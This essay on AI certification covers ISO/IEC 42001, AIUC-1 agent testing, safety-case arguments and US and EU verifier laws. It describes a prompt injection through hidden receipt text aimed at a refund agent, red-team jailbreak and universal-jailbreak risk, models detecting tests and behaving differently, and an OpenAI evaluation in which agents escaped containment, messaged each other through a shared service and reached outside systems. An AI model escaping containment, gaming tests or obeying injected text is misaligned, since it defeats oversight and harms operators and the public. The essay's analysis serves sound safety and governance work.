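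The certificate shows that an auditor found an organised way of managing AI within the stated scope, but not that any product is accurate or safe. The maker of the recruitment program could hold the certificate, record in its risk register that the program ranks women lower, and plan to correct this next year. An auditor might accept the plan, because the standard sets no limit on the difference between how the program ranks women and men.

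The certificate is still useful to a buyer who wants to know whether somebody will investigate a complaint. The buyer should read its scope, since it may cover only one office or product line. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. EN 18286 gives that presumption for quality systems, but conformity with it would not prove that the program ranks people fairly either.

### AIUC-1: tests and insurance for agents

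AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

Certification combines an audit of the company's controls with tests of the agent. Testers try to make it produce harmful or invented answers, leak data, obey an attacker's instructions or misuse its tools. Under the rules published in 2025, a certificate lasted one year and the tests had to be repeated at least every three months. AIUC also planned to update the standard each quarter.

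A holder has therefore shown that its controls satisfied an auditor and that the agent passed particular tests on particular dates. This is more informative about the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The value of a pass still depends on the number of tests, the failures allowed and whether the company had already seen similar tests, so a buyer should ask for the test report.

AIUC combines certification with insurance against losses that agents cause. In early 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents on this basis. Unlike an assessor paid only by the maker, an insurer that pays claims has a financial reason to require rigorous tests. That incentive is weaker if other insurers bear most of the losses while AIUC earns money from each new customer.

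An insurance policy is also limited evidence of safety. It shows that an insurer accepted a risk at a certain price and up to a certain limit, and a high premium can make even a poor risk profitable. Insurers have little claims history for agents, so the price is partly a guess. The policy also covers only the harms named in the contract, which may leave out some that matter to the public.

### A customer-service agent with tools

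Suppose the taxi company introduces an agent that answers passengers' messages, looks up bookings and issues refunds. It runs on another company's language model. It handles 40,000 conversations a month, of which 4,000 end in a refund. Its use is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the company would seek a certificate voluntarily.

| Condition | Difficulty | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
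| Fixed version | The supplier can change the model, and staff can change the instructions, tools or help pages | Contract for a dated model version, record everything else, and retest after changes |
| Bounded use | Passengers can write anything | Limit the agent's actions with ordinary software |
| Listable hazards | Attackers invent new methods | List the harm each tool could do, and limit the worst case |
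| Measurable exposure | Conversations are easy to count, but some failures stay hidden | Log every action and review random samples |

Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier's updates can make it impossible to freeze the certified configuration. If the model changed the day after a quarterly test, the agent might handle about 120,000 conversations before the next test. Using a dated model version solves this only until the supplier withdraws it. Editing a help page can also change the agent's behaviour. If someone writes "we always refund late journeys" without defining "late", the agent may start refunding one-minute delays.

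The statistical methods used for the taxis also work for ordinary errors. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen refunds and find none that the agent should have refused, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such errors below about 0.1%, or four a month. Wrongful refusals are harder to count because many passengers will give up without complaining, so the reviewers should also sample conversations that ended without a refund.

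These methods are not suited to deliberate attacks. Unlike pedestrians, who don't look for clothing that a taxi's detector fails to recognise, attackers search for inputs that make the system fail. For example, a passenger might attach a receipt with hidden text telling the agent to refund every journey on the account. A tester who makes 5,000 varied attempts like this without success can put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.06%. But an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts might still succeed up to six times on average, and can reuse or publish whatever works.

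The company should therefore limit the damage instead of relying on the agent to resist every attack. Software outside the language model could refuse any refund above €100, stop all automatic refunds once they reach €3,000 in a day, and open only the bookings of the passenger who has logged in. Even a successful attack on refunds would cost at most €3,000 a day until somebody noticed. An assessor can check these limits by conventional means, because their code does not depend on how the model interprets a message.

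Such limits do not cover bad advice. If a passenger writes that smoke is coming from under the seat, the agent must alert a human immediately. The fleet may see only a few such messages a year, so the company has to show that the agent does this by testing it on invented messages, in several languages and with spelling mistakes. The company could also send every message from a passenger in a moving taxi to a human as well as to the agent, which would cost more but would not depend on the agent recognising an emergency.

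A certificate for this agent could state that a named version cannot exceed the refund limits or open another passenger's booking, and that it passed specified tests on emergencies. Calling the agent "safe" would go far beyond the evidence. If the company later let the agent unlock doors or redirect a moving taxi, the agent would need a new assessment, because the refund limits would no longer limit the worst harm it could cause.

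## Writing a safety case for a general-purpose AI model

The language model behind the taxi company's refund agent also writes code, answers chemistry questions and runs agents for other businesses. A refund limit doesn't address the risks of those other uses, so the model's developer has to argue that the model itself is safe enough to release.

Much of the current work on such arguments began with two proposals from 2024. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the arguments a developer could use, and Buhl and colleagues (2024) described how companies and regulators could base decisions on them. Both focus on catastrophes, such as an event that kills thousands of people, and do not cover ordinary errors.

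### Three kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues introduce three arguments that a model is safe: it cannot do the harm, safeguards prevent it, or it would not do it. They compare these to a diamond that is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal.

| Argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot do the harm, even without restrictions | It fails safe versions of the dangerous task, after serious efforts to bring out its full ability | Stops being true as models improve |
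| Control: safeguards stop the model and its users | Skilled testers try to get past the safeguards and fail | Real attackers may be more numerous or more patient |
| Trustworthiness: the model could do the harm but would not | It behaves well in a wide range of situations | A rare input may change its behaviour, or it may behave well only during tests |

They add a fourth argument, which relies on a trusted AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe, but judged in 2024 that no AI was credible enough for this. They expect developers to use arguments further down the table as models improve. Inability is the easiest argument to make and can be very strong for a weak model, but it stops working as models become more capable, because a model that could automate half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

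Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case with the acceptance criterion that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy on which abilities call for which safeguards. A safety case that relies on one must show that the model stays below the framework's thresholds and argue that those thresholds are in the right place. Without that argument, the case would show only that the company had followed its own rules.

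### An inability argument, from threat to margin

Suppose a developer wants to release a small language model and claims that the model cannot enable someone with no hacking experience to take over the network that sends instructions to a fleet of driverless taxis. The figures below are invented, and the steps follow Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues.

Security experts first work out how an attacker would use the model. In this example the attack has six steps, from finding a way into the company's network to sending the cars a false command.

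The experts then design proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real attack. They build a copy of the network with no connection to any car. They must also justify this choice, because a copy that is better protected than real networks would make the model look harmless.

The developer next tries to bring out everything the model can do, since a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The experts carry out the attack on the copy themselves, and the developer trains the model on recordings of their work. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues considered this kind of training the best available method, but it can miss an ability if there are too few recordings or if the model could succeed in a way the experts did not demonstrate. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide what it can do. Many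 developers' policies now state that they aim to test a model's full ability, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models.

After this training, the model attempts the whole attack 300 times and never succeeds.

The developer still has to show a margin of safety, because users will find better instructions and tools after release. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of such improvements, and for some further training of the model. Once improvements exceed the allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

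Results on parts of the task show how large the margin is. The testers start the model at each of the six steps in turn, and it completes each one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole attack is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. A model this good has an 80% chance of producing no success in 300 attempts, so the clean result was to be expected. If better tools later double its success at each step to 60%, its chance of completing the attack rises 64-fold, to almost 5%. The developer should withdraw the inability claim. A model that completed each step only 3% of the time would have a real margin, because it would succeed less than once in a billion attempts, or about once in 20 million after the same doubling.

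Even then, the claim covers only people without experience. An attacker who can already do three of the steps needs the first model's help only with the other three, and would succeed about once in 37 attempts.

### What 300 failures leave open

By the 3/n rule, 300 trials with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to 1% per attempt. If users made a million attempts, up to 10,000 could succeed.

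The gap is far wider under a criterion as strict as the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. With a million attempts a year, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 10 trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, but the trials support only a limit of 1 in 100 on the proxy task. The remaining factor of 100 billion would have to come from other claims, such as that few people will try and that hardly any successful break-in could kill 1,000 people. No feasible number of trials would close the gap, so the case depends mostly on the threat analysis and the margin.

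The 1% limit is also valid only if users' attempts resemble the trials, but attackers adapt, as they would with the refund agent. If the true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 trials succeeds, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Once somebody publishes a method that works nearly every time, the average over the original trials no longer predicts how often attacks will succeed.

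In cybersecurity, developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. A safety case for such a model has to rely on safeguards, the model's own behaviour, or both.

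### A case built on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the safeguards argument for an imaginary developer. The developer's assistant could help a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that its safeguards keep the added risk below a set threshold. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, identity checks, and bans for users who keep making suspicious requests.

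The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past these safeguards. Experts write a representative set of the harmful requests a novice would need to make. Paid testers, known as a red team, then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many they obtain and how long it takes. The testers should be more skilled than novices, be paid well for each success, and own no shares in the company. When testers do something that would have lost them an account, the developer tells them and adds the time needed to get a new one to the recorded time, because actually banning them would interrupt the work.

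The next step turns hours of effort into risk. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards leave a and D alone, but people need longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first.

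For the attack on a taxi fleet, suppose 20 novices a year make a serious attempt, and each success causes €50 million of damage. If an attempt needs 60 answers from the model, and the red team takes four hours to get each one past the safeguards, the safeguards add 240 hours, or six working weeks, to an attempt.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | €20 million |
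| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | €100 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 3% | €30 million |

The release adds €10 million a year to the expected damage, and the developer compares this with its threshold.

Testing continues after release, because many more people are then looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer promises to correct the problem within a month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a "universal jailbreak", a simple method that gets past the safeguards for any question. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to complete an attempt.

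This calculation is clearly better than a report that testers found the safeguards "robust", because a reader can dispute each number. However, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of it rests on expert judgement. If 60 novices a year made attempts instead of 20, the estimated added damage would triple.

The method also works only for harms that would take a novice weeks and many requests to cause. If a user could cause the harm in a few days, a response that takes a month would come too late. The calculation leaves out skilled and well-funded groups, and it depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can no longer ban users or repair the filters.

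### Does the argument come too late?

Feakins and colleagues, who approach AI models from safety engineering, object that such cases justify a release only after the model has been built. A developer trains a model, tests it, finds no unacceptable danger and then explains why it is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case begun before training could still change the choice of data or the design of the model.

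This fairly describes the focus of the 2024 proposals. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues concentrate on decisions to deploy a model, and say only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. But design decisions probably cannot provide as much evidence of safety for a language model as for an aircraft. An engineer can calculate how much load a thicker wing spar will bear, but nobody can yet calculate what a model will be unable to do after its developer removes certain documents from the training data. Tests of the finished model therefore still have to provide much of the evidence.

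Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative case, whose top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the developer has to present controls from development, deployment and after release.

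Their weapons example shows how this would guide design. The danger starts with the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant document. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse. That training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also has to consider side effects, since training on human ratings can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

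The sketch makes it easier to see who decided what, and when. But it takes its evidence from published research rather than from an actual model, and it sets no limit on the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but they also observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. The rule would then require every affordable precaution, however little it helped, so it needs a separate limit on tolerable risk to be usable here.

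Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more basic objection in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He wanted companies to publish risk reports instead. When the evidence is poor, a company can write in a risk report that the risk is high or unknown, whereas in a safety case it has to conclude that the system is safe enough.

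Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint repeats an old debate in safety engineering about "paper safety". Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, in which independent experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, and the regulator would read it alongside the safety case before deciding. Feakins and colleagues dislike this too, because the risk case was originally meant to replace the safety case.

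That history is a weak reason to reject the idea. An opposing document written by people with no stake in the release would address Greenblatt's concern, if they get comparable time and access. His preference for risk reports also makes sense for today's most capable models, because a company that cannot yet support a claim of safety should be able to say so without abandoning the exercise.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

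The taxis drive only on mapped streets, stay below 60 km/h and avoid snow. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits. Its developer can restrict who uses it and through which service, but not what they ask about. Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case will often have to cover widespread, open-ended use. Of the four conditions that make certification easier, a general-purpose model most clearly fails the requirement for bounded use, which makes it much harder to list all the hazards.

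A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen engineers deliberately programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and investigators could find the code. A language model, however, may pick up such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More test runs do not help with this, because even 300,000 good results would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

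The 2025 case for safeguards includes a claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This claim rests partly on the view that language models at the time did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Later models may be able to, so each developer needs to test this again for each new model.

The third difference is that an AI model can do harm before anyone releases it, whereas an unfinished car stays in the workshop unless somebody drives it out. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models got past the controls separating them from the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*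 (2026), a Japanese news report.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software components, and they reached the internet through it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike as an outside adviser, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations.

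A safety case written only for public release would not have covered this model. Assessing one agent at a time might also have missed the danger, because the agents cooperated through a shared service. Under the framework from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, developers assess each system separately and then assess how the systems interact, but the developer would still have had to recognize that agents could communicate through a component store.

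OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, left a similar gap. Models at its "High" level need safeguards before release, but only models at its "Critical" level also need them during development. As of July, OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level.

### What developers do now

OpenAI has since moved its reviews earlier. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those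 in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's September guidelines address several of the criticisms above. A colleague who did not write the safety document looks for flaws in its argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the document, and each can veto the run. The company also tracks whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. These details come from 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, which adds that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. The dissent report resembles the proposed risk case, but its author works for the company and may feel the same pressure to continue.

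On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages in a model's life. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work, and another before the public can use it. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment, and monitoring of all frontier models |
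| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Further tests, including by outsiders for the most capable models; filters; investigations of misuse |

Separating use by staff from public release makes sense because a model with access to source code and company systems could do serious damage even with no customers. This is similar to approving the taxi and its deployment separately, except that the AI developer makes both decisions.

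OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem and give the order. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A safety case should therefore state the total time from the first forbidden action to the stop, and support that figure with drills.

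OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows Californian and EU law, still applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal use in only some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. The voluntary reviews of training go further, but the company can change them more easily.

Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR reviewed one in November 2026. Such reports need outside review as much as safety cases do, because the company decides what goes into them.

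Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and includes safety cases. The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to do the harm. In the second, which applies once the model has dangerous abilities, the developer argues that safeguards prevent their use. Feakins and colleagues compare such capability levels with the integrity levels for car parts. Carmakers take their levels from an international standard, but AI developers have no equivalent, so each defines its own.

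Outsiders are beginning to get more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. To check a claim that no agent has reached the internet, for example, an assessor would need to search the raw logs, including those from runs the company left out of its safety case.

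## Deciding who certifies AI models: public authorities or private verifiers

OpenAI admits outside assessors voluntarily, so it decides whom to invite and on what terms. Legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have been working out how far the law should make those decisions instead. They can choose among four designs. A public examiner can test models itself, or licensed private verifiers can test them under an authority that approves their methods. Under voluntary private certification, a developer chooses whether to hire an assessor. Under self-assessment with disclosure, the developer tests its own models and publishes the results.

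California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework for their most capable models and follow it. Outsiders can criticise the framework, but they have to trust the company's reports of most of the test results.

### California: official verifiers, optional audits

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on independent assessment, as CIO Dive reported. The first, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency designate private assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for designating assessors and procedures for ending a designation. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is independent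 of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it sets no minimum level of safety for models. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped the commission.

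It also reduced what a developer gains from certification. In one early version, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to overturn. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to injured people, but it leaves developers with little reason to hire an IVO unless their customers or insurers ask for one.

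The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition might well exclude a test of whether a model could help someone attack a taxi company's network.

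According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who in the previous 12 months was responsible at the company for what is being audited. Their reports must list what they could not examine. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from doing so only during the audit, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the company soon after signing a favourable report.

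Registration does not prove that an auditor is competent, because the law does not require the agency to test auditors' skills before registering them. Auditors send the agency their procedures and any accreditations they hold, and the agency publishes them. It can also investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. Virginia has been more cautious than California, with a law that provides for a study.

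### The FRONTIER Act: compulsory assessment by licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to undergo outside assessment. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two committees the same day. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

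The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
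| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The yearly audit can show only that a company followed its own rules. The IVO also judges whether those rules are good enough, so its work is much closer to reviewing a safety case.

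An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would submit a plan with their tests, methods and staff qualifications, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if, for example, the IVO's methods became obsolete. The same would apply if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

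The developer must give its IVO unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and the IVO must describe any important limits on its access. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the Under Secretary sees them. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the findings.

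The bill's acceptance criterion is weak. Under it, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of causing 10,000 deaths, and an assessor values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A company with billions in revenue could plausibly claim larger benefits, so the model might pass even though its risk would be at least 100,000 times the illustrative limit in Buhl and colleagues' safety case. The bill needs a separate limit on tolerable risk.

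The Under Secretary can also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The bill grew out of one part of a much broader discussion draft from June (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists a budget of $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO.

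The July bill contains neither the budget nor the special pay, so officials might struggle to judge the plans that IVOs submit. It adds a power to stop models, which is not in the summary of the June draft. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The July bill overrides a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date.

### Who can stop a model

The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO no power to block a release. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

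The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. After a hearing, or if the developer does not request one, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days at a time. A developer that disobeys an order can face penalties of $10 million a day. Orders can also cover development and internal use, so they could in principle apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

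Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms. The damage thresholds are the same. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

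The two bills differ more on enforcement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. A critic whom Hashim cites says the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

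There is a reasonable case for involving a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary with a political grudge could shut down a company's main product for weeks, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Hashim, who prefers the FRONTIER Act, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic. But a court may need weeks to hear experts on both sides, and a cyberattack may take hours. A better compromise would be to let the order take effect at once and have a judge review it within a few days.

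The lack of standards for evaluators is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete on "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim says Anthropic's draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. An Anthropic spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies", and the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

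### The European Commission as examiner

The EU comes closest to having a public examiner. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

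The developer does the first round of testing. It can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025, which calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. If the developer's documents are not enough, or independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

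These powers are strong, but developers don't have to apply for approval before releasing a model. The powers resemble those of inspectors who check products already on the market. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which makes it less clear what the Commission could do about a model that only the developer's staff use.

The table sets the four designs side by side, each with its nearest legal or private example.

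| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Can anyone stop a release? | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public examiner (EU) | EU law and the code of practice | Developer first, then the Commission or its experts if needed | Developer for its own tests, the public for the Commission's | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | Lawful access to the EU market |
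| Licensed private verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Congress sets the general test; officials approve each verifier's methods | Licensed IVO | Developer | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | One set of national rules |
| Voluntary private certification (SB 813, or AIUC-1 for agents) | Mostly the assessor or a private body | An assessor the developer chooses | Developer | No | Customers' trust, some help in court, sometimes insurance |
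| Self-assessment with disclosure (SB 53) | Developer | Developer | Developer | No | Speed, low cost and control over its secrets |

Anthropic's draft falls between the second and third rows, because the evaluation is compulsory but the evaluators need no licence.

### Expertise, speed and the number of customers

Fathom, a non-profit organisation, is the main American advocate of IVOs, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the bill's source. Fathom and other supporters argue that private verifiers can hire scarce experts and update their tests faster than a government can. The argument about speed is a good one, because AI models change within months and the aviation standard for machine learning is in its seventh year. The FRONTIER Act would require each IVO to explain how its methods will keep up with the models.

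The idea predates these bills. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Competition then rewards verifiers who find cheaper ways to reach the same outcome. Bullock worries that under Anthropic's draft competition would mostly reward leniency, as it does when verifiers have no required outcome to meet and no licence they could lose.

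The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, is concerned about fragmentation. A developer that sells across the United States might need a registered auditor in California and a differently qualified one elsewhere, each writing a separate report on the same safeguards. Under SB 813, the agency must accept equivalent reports where practicable, which helps only if other states do the same. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Their bill would override state duties on developers in areas such as audits for catastrophic risk, but it would probably leave California's registry in place, because AB 1405 regulates auditors. Overriding state law makes sense if the federal rules are at least as demanding, but a weak federal law would leave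 the whole country with less protection.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, raises two objections to private verification. First, if an evaluator cannot block a release, the developer may release a model even after the evaluator finds a serious danger. Second, so few developers build the most capable models that the government could test them itself.

The arithmetic supports the second objection. If six developers met the "very large" threshold and each needed 15 full-time examiners, the 90 examiners would cost $45 million a year at $500,000 each, including overheads. That is less than half of what the June draft set aside for CAISI. The American aviation authority, by contrast, would need thousands more staff to do without the kind of delegation it used for the 737 MAX.

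Private verification is also more fragile when there are few developers. If three IVOs shared six customers equally, an IVO that upset one of its customers would lose half its income. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the licence, and a yearly report to Congress on the market for IVOs, but it still lets developers choose their IVOs. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests a stronger remedy, in which the Under Secretary would assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a fund that all developers contribute to.

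The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a small verifier, and few firms would enter the market. But near-total immunity goes too far, because a careless verifier would risk only its licence. Capped liability for negligence, backed by insurance, would give verifiers some financial reason to be careful.

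Public authorities struggle to match industry salaries for examiners, and their political superiors may press them to favor a domestic company or punish a critic. It is probably best for government staff to run only the few most dangerous tests, such as those involving weapons or attacks on infrastructure, where they may have secret information about the threats. Private verifiers could review the rest of the safety case.

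### What METR's investigation shows about money and access

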